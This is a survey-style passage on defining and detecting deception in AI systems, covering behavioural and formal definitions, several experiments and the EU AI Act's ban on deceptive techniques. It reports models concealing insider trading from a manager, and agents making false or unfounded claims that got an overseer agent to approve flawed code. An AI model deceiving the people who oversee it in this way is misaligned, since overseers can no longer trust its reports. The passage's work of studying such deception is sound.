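*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. One could test for a belief by trying to change it. Suppose the regulator gives the bot a laboratory report saying that the pills are harmless, and the bot stops dodging questions about addiction. The bot may now believe that the pills are harmless, or it may be playing along with the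 scenario or misleading the regulator. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, according to the paper.

Asking the model has problems too. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The models could not have been remembering different choices, because the text up to that point, and therefore their internal state, was the same in every run. When the text did contain a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. So a model can report a choice it never made. Likewise, the bot's admission after the sale that it knew the pills were addictive may reveal little about its state when it recommended them.

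A false answer is also weak evidence of deception. A language model scores the possible next words, and the program that runs it often picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov showed language models records such as a log with seven warnings, and asked whether the log contained more than five. Random selection could produce the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and some false answers came up even though the model had scored the true one higher. A regulator who can see the scores can rule out such accidents, but a model that scores the false answer higher may be mistaken rather than deceptive.

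### Reading beliefs from behaviour

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines belief and intention only in terms of behaviour, using definitions that Ward and others had developed for causal models of games. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

The paper's first example is a war game. One side, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9, and knows whether it is. It either defends its position or retreats. The other side sees the move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets two points if it isn't attacked, plus one point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the other side attacks only if it sees a retreat.

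When the signaller is weak, its bluff meets the paper's conditions for deception:

- **The other side has a false belief.** It holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If it had observed weakness, it would have attacked.
- **The signaller intends the other side to hold back.** If no attack were coming anyway, the signaller would rather retreat and get three points instead of two.
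- **The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong.** It defends whether it is strong or weak, so it fails the second half of the test for belief.

For the same reason, the signaller doesn't believe that it is *weak* either, although it has observed its own weakness. EVAL's clause requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false, so under this notion of belief the signaller would not count as a deceiver. Neither would a sales bot that has a laboratory report on file and recommends the pills regardless of the report's findings. Anyone who infers beliefs from behaviour therefore needs the weaker condition that the deceiver does not believe the claim, together with the falsity clause that condition requires.

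However, the definition requires the deceiver to intentionally cause only the victim's *decision*, not the victim's false belief. Suppose John has read in a magazine that the pills are harmless, and the bot gets him to buy them by offering a discount. The bot intended the purchase, John has a false belief that matters to his choice, and the bot doesn't share that belief. By this definition, the bot has deceived John, although the discount had nothing to do with what he believed. O'Neill's definition of deception had the same flaw. EVAL gives the right answer if John would have kept his belief anyway.

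Inferring intentions from behaviour requires a further assumption. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition of intention agrees with the one based on an agent's own beliefs and preferences if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. It is doubtful that language models meet this condition. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models play a trading system that has used a secret tip about a merger, and a manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. Gemma leaned 33 percentage points more towards a false "no" when Amy didn't already know the answer than when she did, and Qwen leaned 13 points more. This is some evidence that the models respond to whether a denial can mislead her. But the effect depended on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with a positive wording, and only 8 points and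 1 point with a negative one. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models to maximize returns made them conceal more even when concealment would *lose* the gains, which an agent that only wanted higher returns would not do.

A behavioural definition can still be implemented as a computer program. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a "shield" that checks a policy for deception in every possible situation and rejects the policy during training if it finds any. In the war game and one other small game, agents trained with this shield found the best honest policy. Checking every situation may become impractical in larger games.

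### Deception without intention

The survey *AI Deception* tries to define deception functionally, without relying on intention. Its definition comes from research on animal signals, which studies how a signal benefits its sender. A hoverfly looks like a wasp, so birds leave it alone, and a biologist can call this deception without asking whether the fly intends to deceive. The survey similarly classifies an AI system's signal as deceptive based on how the receiver responds and what the system gains.

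The formal definition still depends on the signaller's beliefs, because it requires the receiver's belief to conflict with them. A hoverfly presumably has no belief about whether it is a wasp, so by this definition it doesn't deceive the bird. A regulator who applies the definition to a language model again has to find out what the model believes. If the definition instead required the receiver's belief to be false, a shopkeeper who profits by honestly passing on a manufacturer's false safety report would be deceiving his customers.

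The survey's discussion of hallucination, which is AI output that is made up or unfaithful to its sources, offers a more practical test. A falsehood counts as strategic if the system produces it more often when it has an incentive to, if it recurs in similar situations, and if it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. A regulator could give the bot a commission on some products and see whether it denies their side effects more often, without needing access to the bot's beliefs. The test also clears the shopkeeper if he repeats such reports just as readily for products that earn him nothing. However, it can only identify a pattern, whereas EVAL classifies each act separately, so it can't show that a bot deceived a particular customer.

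| | Deceives (EVAL) | Causal games | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver's view of the claim | Believes it will be false | Doesn't believe it | Has a belief that conflicts with the victim's |
| Deceiver's aim or foresight | Knows that its act will produce the belief | Intends the victim's decision | Not required |
| Link between act and belief | The act guarantees an avoidable belief | Not required | The victim forms the belief on receiving the signal |
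| Must the belief be false? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the belief affect what the victim does? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the deceiver gain? | No | No, but its utility determines what it intends | Yes, at least potentially |

### What experiments count as deception

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce other AI agents. They define persuasion as using arguments and framing, deception as introducing false information, and coercion as threatening or imposing negative consequences. In three of their five settings, one agent asks an overseer agent to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent which method to use and compared the results with baseline runs without that instruction.

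They count a statement as a false claim if another language model finds that it contradicts the scenario's documents. After each run, they also ask the agent whether it said anything it believed was false.

| Instruction to the first agent | Runs | Runs with a false claim | Runs with a false claim and an admission | Change in approval rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10,880 | 3.5% | 0.6% | – |
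| Persuade | 11,312 | 56.7% | 18.4% | +18.9 points |
| Deceive | 10,844 | 77.5% | 65.0% | +31.2 points |
| Coerce | 10,800 | 42.2% | 19.8% | +5.7 points |

Over half of the agents instructed to persuade made false claims, although their instructions forbade fabrication. The study's comparison of persuasion with deception therefore partly compares two groups of agents that said false things. When Smith and colleagues kept only the runs where the agent tried to persuade and followed its instructions, persuasion still raised approval by 17.7 points.

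The false-claim check tests for truth, which is not part of EVAL's definition, and the question asked afterwards is a proxy for the clause about the deceiver's belief. Smith and colleagues suggest treating the false claims an agent admits as a lower bound on deliberate deception. This is optimistic, because Shkolnikov found that models can report choices they never made. Models also differ widely in how often they admit that their false claims were false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 18 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. The study also does not measure the overseer's beliefs directly. An approval shows that the overseer's decision changed, which is closer to influence in EVAL than to persuasion.

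The checker doesn't count a claim as false if the documents neither confirm nor contradict it. This matters most in the code review, where agents often won approval with claims about the deployment that they had no way of knowing were true, such as which traffic a load balancer lets through. The overseer repeated these claims as fact. Among agents instructed to deceive, 48 percent of code reviews with a false claim ended in approval, compared with 44 percent of those without one. In a review of compliance with privacy law, the figures were 48 and 16 percent.

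In BIC's terms, confidently asserting something that one has no opinion about is bullshit. If it convinces the overseer, it is also smooth-talking in EVAL, at least with the repaired definition. Judging by these numbers, it worked about as well in code review as making false claims, although the numbers don't come from a randomized comparison. A study that only counts contradicted statements will miss it, along with omissions and misleading framing, both of which can deceive in EVAL.

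Smith and colleagues told their agents to deceive, whereas *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* looks for deception that nobody has asked for. The researchers gave 16 language models puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" in random order, and the model must say whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. The chain is either complete or missing one link. Chains have 3 to 80 people, and there are 1,000 puzzles of each kind at each length.

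The study calculates two scores:

- The **deceptive intention score** compares accuracy on complete and broken chains. If a model gets 90 percent of the complete chains right and 60 percent of the broken ones, its score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A positive score means that the model leans towards finding connections, and a negative score means that it leans towards denying them. Puzzles with the question reversed cancel out any preference for the word "yes" or "no".
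- The **deceptive behaviour score** is the probability that a model gets a broken chain wrong and then correctly answers an easier question about a shorter stretch around the same gap. The study treats the easier answer as the model's real belief.

For most models, both scores rise as the chain gets longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini start to contradict themselves at 20 people, and the weaker phi-4 at 5. Models that score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other, with a rank correlation above 0.69. According to the paper, neither score alone establishes deception, but high values of both are strong evidence of it.

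This conclusion doesn't follow. Shkolnikov objects that the second answer shows only what a model favours after an easier question, and that the errors could come from limited ability. In fact, a single honest habit can raise both scores. Suppose a model assumes that a chain is complete whenever it fails to spot a gap. It will get complete chains right and long broken ones wrong, which raises the intention score. Because it can still spot the gap in a shorter stretch, its behaviour score rises too. Someone who overlooks a missing link among eighty shuffled facts, and notices it when asked about a smaller group, hasn't lied to anyone. (This explanation doesn't fit o3-mini, which leans towards denying connections.)

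A mismatch between an agent's words and its later actions is easier to observe than its beliefs. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had AI agents compete for resources and announce their future attacks. Deception appeared even when the agents had no explicit permission to lie. But broken announcements alone don't show whether an agent lied or changed its mind. In EVAL, that distinction depends on what the agent believed when it made the announcement.

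### From lies to moral verdicts

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, present a program that classifies statements and then applies several moral theories to them. It compares what a speaker says with a list of the speaker's beliefs and a list of facts:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
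| The speaker doesn't believe it | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

Their test case is Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta, who in their version lies twice. He thinks Gris is at his family's house. He first tells his interrogators that Gris is in Madrid, which is an objective lie, and then that Gris is in the cemetery, which is an erroneous lie because Gris really is there.

The moral theories disagree about these lies. Kant's absolute duty of honesty forbids both lies. Benjamin Constant, who argued with Kant about lying in the 1790s, held that a murderer has no right to the truth, and a rule based on his view permits both. A theory that judges by actual consequences permits the Madrid lie but not the cemetery lie, which gets Gris killed. A theory that judges by expected consequences recommends saying "Madrid" and escaping while the interrogators search there, because this is the only plan that Ibbieta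 expects to harm nobody. In the program, the honest answer would also have kept Gris alive, because Ibbieta was wrong about where Gris was.

The program models honesty more crudely than BIC does. It treats anything missing from the speaker's list of beliefs as something the speaker thinks is false. A seller with no opinion about some pills therefore counts as lying if he calls them harmless, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't represent bullshit. The program doesn't represent an intention to deceive either, so an obvious joke also counts as a lie. It also doesn't record what the hearer comes to believe. The interrogators search a place if they would find the statement credible.

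The program can therefore identify lies but not deception, and its consequentialist theories count only the events that follow from a lie. This works for Ibbieta, whose lies matter because of where they send the interrogators, but less well for the doctor who tells a dying patient that the illness is curable, because the patient's false belief may be the main result. Icard and colleagues say that a theory in which knowledge has value for its own sake would need to count such effects on belief as events.

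### The European ban on deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

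The logics can express parts of each element:

| Element of the ban | What the logics can express | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Knowingly causing a belief that one thinks is false (EVAL), or doing so deliberately and covertly (KBE) | A practice that misleads only some of the people it reaches |
| Distorted decision | Making an action the only rational choice when this was not inevitable (EVAL) | Impaired reasoning, and what the person would otherwise have decided |
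| Significant harm | A course of events that is bad for someone (EVAL) | How serious and how likely the harm is |

The bot that sells John addictive pills seems to meet all three conditions. If he believed its message but decided not to buy, the bot would still have deceived him in EVAL, without distorting his decision.

The advertiser who tests thousands of messages may not know that its most effective messages mislead customers. An effect on behaviour is enough for the second element of the ban, but EVAL's definitions of persuasion and influence both require knowledge. One could drop the operator Kpostᵢ and add the condition that the belief is false. But the act would still have to guarantee the belief, so a message that fools three readers in ten would not qualify. The word "purposefully" may also require some aim behind the technique itself. KBE or Ward and colleagues' test of intention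 could describe such an aim better than EVAL, which represents only foresight.

EVAL also has trouble representing what a person would otherwise have decided. [i dstit] requires only that some other outcome was possible. If John would almost certainly have bought the same pills without the message, the bot may still count as influencing him in EVAL, but it has probably not changed his decision. A causal model can directly represent the comparison between his decisions with and without the message.

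EVAL's kinds of deception don't match the ban's requirement of harm either, because they depend on what the deceiver expects. The bot that wrongly believes harmless pills are addictive is a malevolent deceiver, although it is unlikely that anyone will be hurt. A seller who lies about a dangerous remedy, convinced it will help customers, is a benevolent deceiver, but the ban could still apply to that seller's system.

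The ban doesn't require the deceptive strategy to be the model's own. Shkolnikov considers it unresolved whether the strategy is the model's own, because it can come from the instructions or from training. In the trading experiment, telling the models *how* to mislead Amy, rather than giving them only a motive, increased their preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 points for Qwen. The source of the strategy matters for deciding whether a model has aims of its own, but not for deciding whether a company has sold a deceptive system.

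The purpose of the system does matter under the Act. Starace and colleagues point out that the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Act does not cover systems developed solely to study deceptive stimuli. None of the logics would distinguish an experimental bot from a commercial one that sends the same message with the same knowledge.

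The ban also concerns the behaviour of people, while an agent in these logics can be a program. Suppose the bot deceives an AI agent that shops for John, instead of John himself. EVAL's definition applies unchanged, but a regulator would have to show that the bot distorted a decision John made, and he may never have made one.
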